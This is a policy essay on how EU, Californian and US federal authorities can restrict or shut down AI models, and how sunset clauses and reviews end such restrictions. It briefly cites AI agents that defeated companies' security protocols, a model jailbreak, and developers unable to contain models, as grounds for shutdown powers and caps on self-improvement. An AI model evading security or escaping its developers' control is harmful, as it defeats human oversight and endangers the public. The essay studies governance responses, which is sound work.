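Anthropic could delay its own model without anyone's permission, but a government that wants to restrict someone else's model may find that another authority also claims the right to decide and sees no reason for a restriction. Italy stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data in 2023, but ChatGPT stayed available in France and Germany. If every authority had to agree before any of them could act, none could act until the most reluctant one agreed. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have found several ways to avoid this, and under each one a different party bears the consequences of a mistake.

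### One country's ban and the others' objections

The EU's AI Act lets a single country act before disagreements are resolved. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority, the office that checks whether products obey EU rules, evaluates an AI system when it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds a breach of the Act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days.

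If the company doesn't do enough, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the system in its own country. It then sends the European Commission and the other member states its evidence and the company's arguments. Article 81 sets out what happens if anyone objects.

| | Most breaches | Prohibited practices, such as social scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Time for others to object | 3 months | 30 days |
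| Time for the Commission to decide, counted from the notification | 6 months | 60 days |

Suppose in 2028 the Dutch authority bans a program that ranks job applicants, and notifies the other national authorities on March 1. If nobody objects by June 1, the law treats the ban as justified, and the other countries must restrict the program too. If Poland objects in May, the Commission consults the Dutch authority and the company, and has until September 1 to decide. It can either require restrictions in all 27 countries or make the Dutch lift their ban. Until it decides, the program remains banned in the Netherlands but on sale in Poland.

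Silence counts as agreement, so a reluctant country cannot block a measure by doing nothing. The deadlines are an improvement on how disputes over genetically modified crops were handled, when national bans outlasted the EU's own assessments by years. Limiting the first ban to one country also limits the harm from a false alarm and lets researchers compare places with and without the ban, as Italy's ban did. But a company with most of its customers in the Netherlands might go out of business before a mistaken ban there was lifted.

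The procedure normally requires a breach of the Act, not just a danger. Article 82 separately lets authorities act against high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

For now the national authorities have few breaches to cite, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as hiring were moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The bans on prohibited practices have applied since February 2025, and the amendments did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

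### What the Commission can do about a general-purpose model

Under the AI Act, only the Commission, working through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, though a national authority can ask the Commission to act. The companies' duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
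|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | When it needs them to assess whether the company is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an interface or to the source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| 93 | Require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When "necessary and appropriate", with a further condition for measures that reduce a risk |

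Systemic risks are those that the most capable models could pose to health, safety, rights or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office if it has reason to suspect a model poses a concrete risk at the European level. The panel can't restrict models itself, but its alerts make it harder for the Commission to overlook a danger for political reasons.

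Before using any of these powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The promises Anthropic made to get Fable 5 back online had no comparable legal form.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat this condition for restricting or recalling a model, so read literally, it makes the harsher measures easier to impose. EU judges would probably reject that reading, because the general principle of proportionality requires stronger reasons for more severe measures. Until they rule, companies and the Commission can dispute whether the Commission must evaluate a model before taking it off the market.

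Whether the Commission must finish an evaluation before acting under Article 93 matters most in an emergency. An evaluation requires the AI Office to consult a board of national representatives, obtain access and run tests, and Article 93 sets no deadline for any of this. If the Commission has to finish first, it could not act within an afternoon, as the US Commerce Department did against Fable 5. It can fine a company that refuses a request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the fine does not itself switch off the model.

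### California's emergency shutdown power

Officials in California want a power that takes effect within hours. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. He signed a weaker bill, SB 53, the following year. While it was under debate, California Assembly staff noted that it did not require developers to maintain that ability.

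By September 2026 Newsom had changed his mind. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons, and AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols. The order revived the shutdown idea from the vetoed bill, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Newsom convened four outside experts, and on November 18 his administration published its recommendations as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

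Saxena (2026) reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state could order an emergency shutdown if an AI system was imminently dangerous and its developer could not or would not bring it under control. Such an order comes before any hearing, because the danger could spread while the company contested it.

The requirement that the developer has failed to act is sensible, since a company that is already fixing the problem usually understands its system better than the state does. But the requirement would rarely decide a disputed case, because a developer who thinks the danger is trivial will refuse to act, as Amodei reportedly did when officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The state would then say that the developer was unwilling to contain the danger, and the outcome would depend on whether the danger was imminent.

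An AI agent breaking into hospital networks while its developer struggled to stop it would clearly meet California's test. The Fable jailbreak probably would not have, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things. The test is therefore narrower than the "unacceptable risk" that Lutnick cited, although officials could still interpret "imminent" too broadly.

A developer that cannot contain a model may not be able to obey a shutdown order either. Presumably for this reason, the state also wants companies to develop containment protocols in advance and have them verified, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment, and companies would have to report more incidents. These duties may be more useful than the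 shutdown power, because an official who must decide within hours needs to know beforehand how a model works and who can turn it off.

The order could affect people far beyond California. By the state's count, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. If one of them had to shut a model down completely, users in Texas and Germany would lose it too, though they could not vote for the officials responsible.

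### Due process and free speech

The US Constitution normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before a state takes its property, such as a profitable AI model. But the Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it let the city seize and destroy rotting poultry without a hearing because the owner could sue afterwards.

A closer precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). Federal law let inspectors close a strip mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The owner could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. A lower court ruled that these immediate closures violated the owners' rights, but the Supreme Court upheld them, partly because the law defined the danger and guaranteed a prompt hearing.

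A California shutdown law built the same way would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. Its weak point would be the evidence. A mine inspector can often see the hazard, such as a dam about to give way, but an official judging an AI model may have only a test result that experts interpret differently. Mistakes would probably be more common, so a fast hearing would matter more. The Fable order ended after 18 days without a court ruling, so a right to a hearing within a month would not have helped Anthropic's customers. Orders about slower dangers don't need the exception, because the state can hear the company before they take effect, as the EPA does in an ordinary pesticide suspension.

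Free speech raises harder questions, because courts have not settled how much of what an AI company does counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about posting encryption programs on a website, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

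An order that forbids a developer to publish something may count as a prior restraint, the limit on speech that American courts tolerate least. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films, requires the censor to go to court quickly and bear the burden of proof. A state that stopped a developer from publishing model weights might have to meet this standard. It would have an easier case for stopping a hosted agent from attacking other people's computers, since hacking is conduct, even if the agent does it by writing text.

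Officials might also use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike. This is plausible, since Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in the press. Requiring officials to publish their evidence for a shutdown within days would make such abuse easier to expose.

Not all civil-liberties groups have been hostile. In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, welcomed the September order as a chance for a thoughtful debate about AI's harms. But they were responding to the order that commissioned the recommendations, two months before the shutdown proposal became public, so they weren't endorsing that proposal.

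### A power to limit automated research

California's other new power would be standby authority to cap research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI, once that research creates a material risk of catastrophe. The report adds, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

AI Special Session's *Newsom* quotes that sentence and rejects it. It calls on lawmakers to impose the cap now, because AI moves faster than government and it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. The argument has some force, because the trigger would be hard to apply. Anthropic and METR, with access to much of the same evidence, could not say with confidence whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed. Officials would face the harder question of whether faster research had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

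Standby authority still has an advantage over starting from nothing. Legislators can argue about the legal basis, the method of measurement and the penalties before an emergency, so only one question remains when the state needs to act. The value of standby authority depends on whether anyone is watching for the trigger. Without a duty to monitor, the power could sit unused, as the EPA's power to suspend DCPA over a missing study did.

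Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker support the campaign. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes their Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced in December. The act would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies can devote to self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Each company would also have to submit monthly safety reports for independent verification.

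Limiting the share of its chips that a company may use for self-improvement resembles the cap on computing power that Lifland prefers to capability thresholds. However, a limit on the share lets the number of chips grow as the company buys more. Suppose the cap is 20% and a company has 500,000 chips, so it can use 100,000 of them for self-improvement. If it buys another 250,000, it can use 150,000. To keep the number at 100,000, the emergency services office would have to lower the cap to about 13%, and lower it again every time the company expanded. The office would also need to decide what counts as self-improvement, since a company could honestly describe the same experiment as safety research or as work on a better coding tool.

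The quarterly adjustment is a good feature because, like the Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews, it would let officials loosen or tighten the limit without passing a new law.

Newsom may not be in office long enough to sign any of these proposals. On November 23 he asked lawmakers to pass his legislation within 30 days. On December 1 he said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could "fast-track their administrative work" before the bills passed, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). Laws passed in a special session could take effect immediately. But a new legislature was due to be sworn in on December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, was more likely than Newsom to call such a session. Becerra has said he wants to put "real shutdown authority into the law" and has called the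 recommendations a starting point.

A governor can use an executive order to prepare state agencies, for example by having them get ready to certify testers. But an order is a poor substitute for legislation when the state wants to shut down a private company's product, because a court would ask which law gave the governor that power.

### Rules that take effect before the public can comment

Federal agencies in the United States can sometimes make binding rules quickly without new legislation. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, consider them, and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. This often takes more than a year. An agency can skip the comments if it has "good cause" to find that they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In that case, the agency often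 issues an interim final rule, which takes effect first, and invites comments afterwards.

Judges want a specific reason when an agency issues a rule without first taking public comments. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the federal health department enforce an interim rule requiring COVID-19 vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities that receive federal money. The department had said that waiting for comments would endanger patients that winter. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit struck down an interim rule that let the engine maker Navistar pay penalties instead of meeting an emissions limit. The rule mainly helped one company avoid the consequences of its own decisions, which the court did not consider an emergency.

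An AI regulator that relied on good cause would therefore have a much stronger case if it had evidence that attackers were using a particular flaw and could do serious damage before a comment period ended. The general observation that AI develops quickly would not be enough.

Interim final rules also often become permanent without the promised review. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) examined a sample of 123 major rules that agencies had issued without proposing them first. The agencies asked for comments on 77 of them, but for 26 of those they neither issued a follow-up rule nor otherwise responded. Japan lost its case at the WTO for a similar failure to review, but an American agency that ignores comments on an interim rule may face no consequence unless someone sues.

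The most ambitious interim final rule on AI was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It let companies export advanced AI chips fairly freely to 18 allies, in limited quantities to most other countries, and hardly at all to countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful models, unless the developer had published them.

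The department did not have to show good cause, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual procedure. The exemption makes export law attractive to an administration that wants to act quickly, and the same law was part of the basis for the Fable order. But the exemption also means that a judge would not ask at that point why the agency couldn't wait.

The diffusion rule was formally in force from January 13, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, and comments were due by the same day. The chipmaker Nvidia complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them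 as second-class.

One benefit of the four-month delay was that the new administration could drop the rule before companies had paid the full cost of complying. But nobody learned whether the rule would have kept chips away from the Chinese military. The two administrations had much the same evidence about smuggling but disagreed about how much commercial and diplomatic damage was worth accepting to prevent it. An election settled that dispute, which more research would not have done. A rule that an outgoing government issues without consulting its critics is especially vulnerable to being dropped after an election, because the critics have no stake in it when they take over.

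### Who could block a model under the bills in Congress

Three federal bills, none of which is law, would replace improvised orders with a permanent regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026.

Three proposals differ in what must happen before a model reaches the public. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval, so the developer would have to persuade the regulator, and any delay would keep the model off the market. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards. Without them, a regulator would find it harder to show a developer what it had done wrong. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government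 evaluators inside the companies, which should help officials judge a danger quickly, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. President Trump, by contrast, ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

If Congress passed one of these bills and California passed its own, a developer would need to satisfy both governments. Either could block a model that the other considered safe, and neither could make the other lift its block without going to court. This protects the public if one regulator is careless or too close to the companies, but it also means that the more worried regulator always prevails. In Europe, the Commission can tell a national authority to lift a mistaken ban within six months. The American bills don't assign anyone to settle such disagreements.

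## Sunset clauses, review dates and the way out

A law that lets any authority block a model also has to settle how a block ends. The most important question is what happens if nobody acts, because agencies are busy and legislatures are often deadlocked.

| Way of ending | If nobody acts | Who has to do the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The measure ends | Anyone who wants it back, by starting again | The US ban on certain assault weapons, which ended in 2004 after ten years |
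| Expiry unless renewed | The measure ends | Its supporters, through a set renewal procedure | The EU's one-year authorizations for medicines |
| Compulsory review without expiry | The measure continues | Its opponents, since a review need not change anything | The review duty in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement |
| Release on proof | The measure continues | The restricted company | Italy's list of conditions for ChatGPT |

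Sunset clauses and review dates are nearly the same for a legislature, which can always pass an expired law again. They differ more for an agency, which may have a quick way to renew an order or none at all.

### The theory of temporary laws

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) points out that a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in what happens by default, since Congress can repeal a permanent law and extend a temporary one. But getting anything through both chambers takes so much effort that the default often decides the outcome. With a sunset clause, the people who want to keep the law have to make that effort.

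A sunset clause also reduces the money at stake when a restriction is first adopted. Suppose a restriction is worth $10 million a year to a company whose rival it hampers, and the company values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A permanent restriction is then worth $100 million (10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on), while a three-year restriction is worth $27.1 million. The company will spend less to get the three-year restriction, and the rival, which has less to lose, will probably spend less to stop it.

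Supporters of a temporary law must spend political effort again when it comes up for renewal. In an invented example, a permanent law takes 100 units of effort to pass. If a three-year law takes 60 each time, one renewal brings its total to about 104 after the same discounting. If it takes 55 each time, the total is about 95. Gersen concludes that neither kind of law always takes more effort, though laws with very short terms probably do.

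The strongest argument for sunset clauses is that they let lawmakers decide again with better information, which is valuable when the first decision is likely to be wrong. People also tend to overestimate a danger that has just frightened them, and a temporary law lets politicians respond without committing for decades. Repeated votes may also make lobbyists more honest, because lawmakers can punish a company at renewal if it misled them the first time. That could matter a great deal for AI, since developers hold most of the evidence.

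Gersen also warns that if a temporary rule requires expensive changes, companies may stall and hope it lapses. The rule then looks ineffective, and lawmakers drop it even though it would have worked if companies had expected it to last. Sunsets therefore work best when the new evidence comes from outside research rather than from how companies respond. Stalling could undermine a one-year duty to rebuild the security of data centers, but not a two-month hold on a release while testers examine the model.

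James Madison worried that every expiry date would set off a new round of lobbying. Gersen is less sure, because each temporary deal is worth less, which should reduce lobbying but also means smaller groups can afford to compete for it. Kysar (2011) is much more critical of sunsets, arguing in *Lasting legislation* that they harm the political process and don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

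### What happens when the date arrives

Lawmakers do not always reconsider expiring laws carefully, but they do not renew all of them either. Gersen had only a mixed set of American examples, not comprehensive data. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring. In 1992 it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire. It debated the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act intensely before renewing most of them in 2006.

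One temporary law that Gersen studied has far outlasted its original term. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers largely stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share their losses for three years. Gersen thought the program might have been unnecessary, because the market had largely recovered by the time it began. Congress extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and it now runs until the end of 2027.

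The largest experiment with sunset laws was in American states, about half of which passed them from 1976. The laws required periodic review of agencies, which would close unless the legislature kept them. Enthusiasm faded quickly because the reviews took a lot of staff time and produced few visible benefits. Gersen cites a study of Tennessee which found that legislators did review agencies more. He also cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's judgment that states had abolished only trivial regulations. Occupational licensing was a frequent subject of these reviews, but in 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons reported only eight cases in 40 years of a state ending licensing for an occupation.

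So a sunset clause seems to produce reviews more reliably than it ends the measures under review. But the state experience may be a poor guide to AI. Licensed barbers and their boards fight for licensing because it keeps competitors out. Most AI developers would fight a restriction, and they would only have to block its renewal. A restriction on frontier models might therefore be unusually likely to lapse, unless a leading company found that it hampered rivals more than itself.

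Reviewing expiring laws also takes up lawmakers' time, and a legislature that puts a short sunset on every measure will not have time to study any of them properly. According to figures Gersen cites, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs in 1992.

### The genetic engineering rules that loosened with the evidence

Rules can also relax without an expiry date. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might escape and infect people. They had almost no data on how likely this was, so they also called for an international meeting to decide what to do next.

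Seven months later, in February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, but that a few experiments should still wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and also required weakened bacteria for riskier work.

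The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes researchers added. NIH scientists tested one of the original fears by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH loosened the guidelines in December 1978 and several more times in the following years. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt.

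This worked under conditions that other measures often lack. The NIH had a standing committee to revise the rules, which it could do without asking Congress. The restricted scientists wanted to show that their work was safe, and they could test the feared accidents in a sealed laboratory. Each relaxation was small enough to reverse.

An obvious weakness of the arrangement was that many of the people judging the risk wanted to do the research. They seem to have judged it correctly, but an AI company in the same position would have far more money at stake. The bacteria also changed little from year to year, unlike frontier models, so each new finding added to the last.

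### The gain-of-function pause and its disputed replacement

Biologists fared much worse with gain-of-function research, which in this dispute meant experiments that could make a virus more dangerous or more contagious. In 2011 it emerged that two laboratories had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause of 60 days, but it lasted a year.

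In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily, though the NIH later let some projects continue. The pause had no end date and would last until the government adopted a new policy on such research.

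That exit condition let the pause end once the government adopted a policy, even if the risks were still disputed. The government commissioned a long assessment of risks and benefits, but it could not settle the central dispute because nobody had good data on how often a laboratory accident would start an outbreak. In December 2017, more than three years after the pause began, the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which a panel would review the most dangerous proposals before they were funded. The NIH lifted the pause the same day.

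Critics objected that the panel worked in secret and that the framework covered too few experiments. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the department had not explained how to judge whether an experiment could be "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous pathogen. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the Biden policy.

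The contrast with recombinant DNA is partly luck, since reassuring experiments were easier to do in the 1970s. Testing whether an altered flu virus can spread is itself the kind of experiment in dispute. Some tests of dangerous AI abilities have the same problem, because a developer may have to build the capable model before anyone can measure it. But the government could still have made better use of the pause on virus research by funding studies of laboratory accidents and saying what findings would justify lifting the pause.

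### The EU message-scanning law that lapsed and came back

Europe's rules on scanning private messages justify both of the usual fears about sunset clauses. EU privacy law generally forbids companies from monitoring messages without users' consent. In December 2020 this ban began to cover webmail and messaging apps, some of which were already scanning for images of child sexual abuse. In 2021 the EU passed an exception that let them continue for three years while it wrote a permanent law. The ban would return when the exception expired.

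The European Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022, but negotiations continued, and in 2024 the EU extended the exception to April 3, 2026. In December 2025 the Commission asked for two more years. Parliament supported a narrower exception until August 2027, according to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*, but could not reach a deal with the Council, which represents the member states. On March 26, 2026, Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, and the exception lapsed.

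Germany's federal police had warned of a drastic fall in tips about child abuse. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reports that they still received more than 10,000 a month after the lapse. The number fell slightly, but the police said it often fluctuated and that they had so far found no concrete connection with the lapse. Only a little more than half of the tips concerned anything criminal.

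The effect was small mainly because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced they would keep scanning. They relied on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. *After the sunset*, a study of temporary laws, argues that such laws can keep influencing behavior after they expire, and this looks like an example.

The lapse showed that an expiry date can pass without the disaster that supporters of renewal predict, but Meister goes too far in concluding that the exception was unnecessary. The figures cover one country and less than three months, and they don't show what would happen if the companies stopped scanning. By continuing to scan, the companies also took a legal risk that smaller ones might avoid.

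Parliament changed its position in July. It had earlier refused to let scanning continue without judicial review, but it now accepted that courts could not easily approve each case, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. In return, it wanted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Council agreed to this to restore the exception without delay, as CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* explains, and completed the adoption on July 23. The exception had lapsed for almost four months, and the lapse led Parliament and the Council to a compromise they had not reached before the deadline.

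*Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) keeps the new exception in force until April 3, 2028. Companies must publish yearly reports on what they find and how often their tools are wrong, and member states must publish the number of convictions. These duties are sensible because the earlier evidence was poor. Countries had counted victims and convictions in different ways, and many could not say which cases began with a scan. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, an opponent of scanning, quotes the Commission's 2025 evaluation as finding that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the earlier exception was proportionate.

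The timetable is less sensible. The Commission has 18 months from the law's entry into force to report on how it is working. That puts the deadline in early 2028, about two months before the law expires. In the previous round, the Commission proposed an extension three and a half months before the deadline, which was not enough time. Whether the report finds that scanning does little good or that it saves many children, lawmakers will hardly have time to act.

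The permanent law remains unfinished. In June, after four years of negotiations, the Council wanted to let companies scan all users, while Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). The exception was meant to last three years but will have lasted more than six by its next expiry date. But if it had been permanent from the start, opponents of scanning encrypted messages would have had much less leverage.

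### Expiry and review in AI laws

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, combines a sunset clause with a requirement to plan for lasting federal oversight. The US Department of Energy would have to set up a program within 90 days to test the most advanced AI systems. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The department would have 360 days to send Congress the oversight plan, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Quiver Quantitative. The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced and has not become law.

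Critics fear that the program would expand beyond its purpose. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) describes its compulsory disclosure and fines as "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to become active regulation. That may well be the intention, since the bill calls for a plan for permanent oversight. But Congress would have to vote for that oversight, and by then it would have test results that it lacks now.

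Seven years is too long for a review date on AI. Seven years before the bill's introduction, OpenAI had only just published its first GPT model. Gersen expects people to treat a law with a distant expiry date much like a permanent one, at least in its early years. The 360-day plan is therefore the more useful deadline, although nothing would force Congress to act on it.

A long temporary rule can favor developers too. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of the ban wanted to give Congress time to write a national standard, but if the ban had become law, anyone who preferred no standard could have waited.

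China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to companies that only do research. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and keep forbidden political content out of their answers. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms.

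Despite their name, the measures have no end date, and none of their 24 articles requires a review. Chinese officials call rules "interim" when they expect to change them, but the label doesn't oblige them to. China's interim regulations on value-added tax took effect in 1994 and lasted until a permanent law replaced them in 2026. Without an end date, the AI rules can't lapse by accident, but companies also have no date on which they can demand that the government justify them again. Officials did soften the measures before they took effect, dropping a proposed three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content.

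Several laws require reviews without setting an expiry date. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027. These reviews suit technical details that become outdated, such as computing power thresholds, but they put little pressure on an authority to change a restriction it would prefer to leave alone.

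### Choosing what happens in a deadlock

Some people want temporary rules to expire early because they fear the rules will become permanent, while others fear a lapse at the worst moment and want the rules to continue until someone shows they are unnecessary. Both groups can cite the EU's scanning law, so it is better to decide separately for each measure whether it expires or continues by default.

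The balance-of-harms rule can help lawmakers choose the default, which is what happens at the deadline if they have learned nothing new or can't agree. In the earlier invented example, the rule supported limiting sales to vetted customers but not a lasting ban. If the evidence hasn't changed by the deadline, the ban should therefore lapse and the sales limit should continue. A law could end the ban automatically after two months and keep the sales limit, with regular reviews. This would also prevent the product from going from fully banned to unrestricted overnight.

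A legislature can limit renewals by requiring a published assessment before each vote or by capping their number. Britain might have faced a harder choice over treated sugar beet seed if its government could have used the emergency power only twice. A cap is risky if the danger is real and the research is slow, so it suits expensive restrictions better than cheap ones.

A law can guard against an accidental lapse by keeping a measure in force for a short period, and for longer only if the regulator makes progress. For example, the EPA's emergency suspensions end after 90 days unless the agency has started cancellation. A hold on an AI model could likewise end after 30 days unless the regulator had begun an evaluation and published the question it was trying to answer.

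An interim measure that ends when the company passes a test works only if the company can pass it, so the test can't require a model to have no jailbreaks at all. If the regulator controls access to the testers, it also needs a deadline for scheduling the test, because otherwise it could keep the product off the market by not scheduling one.
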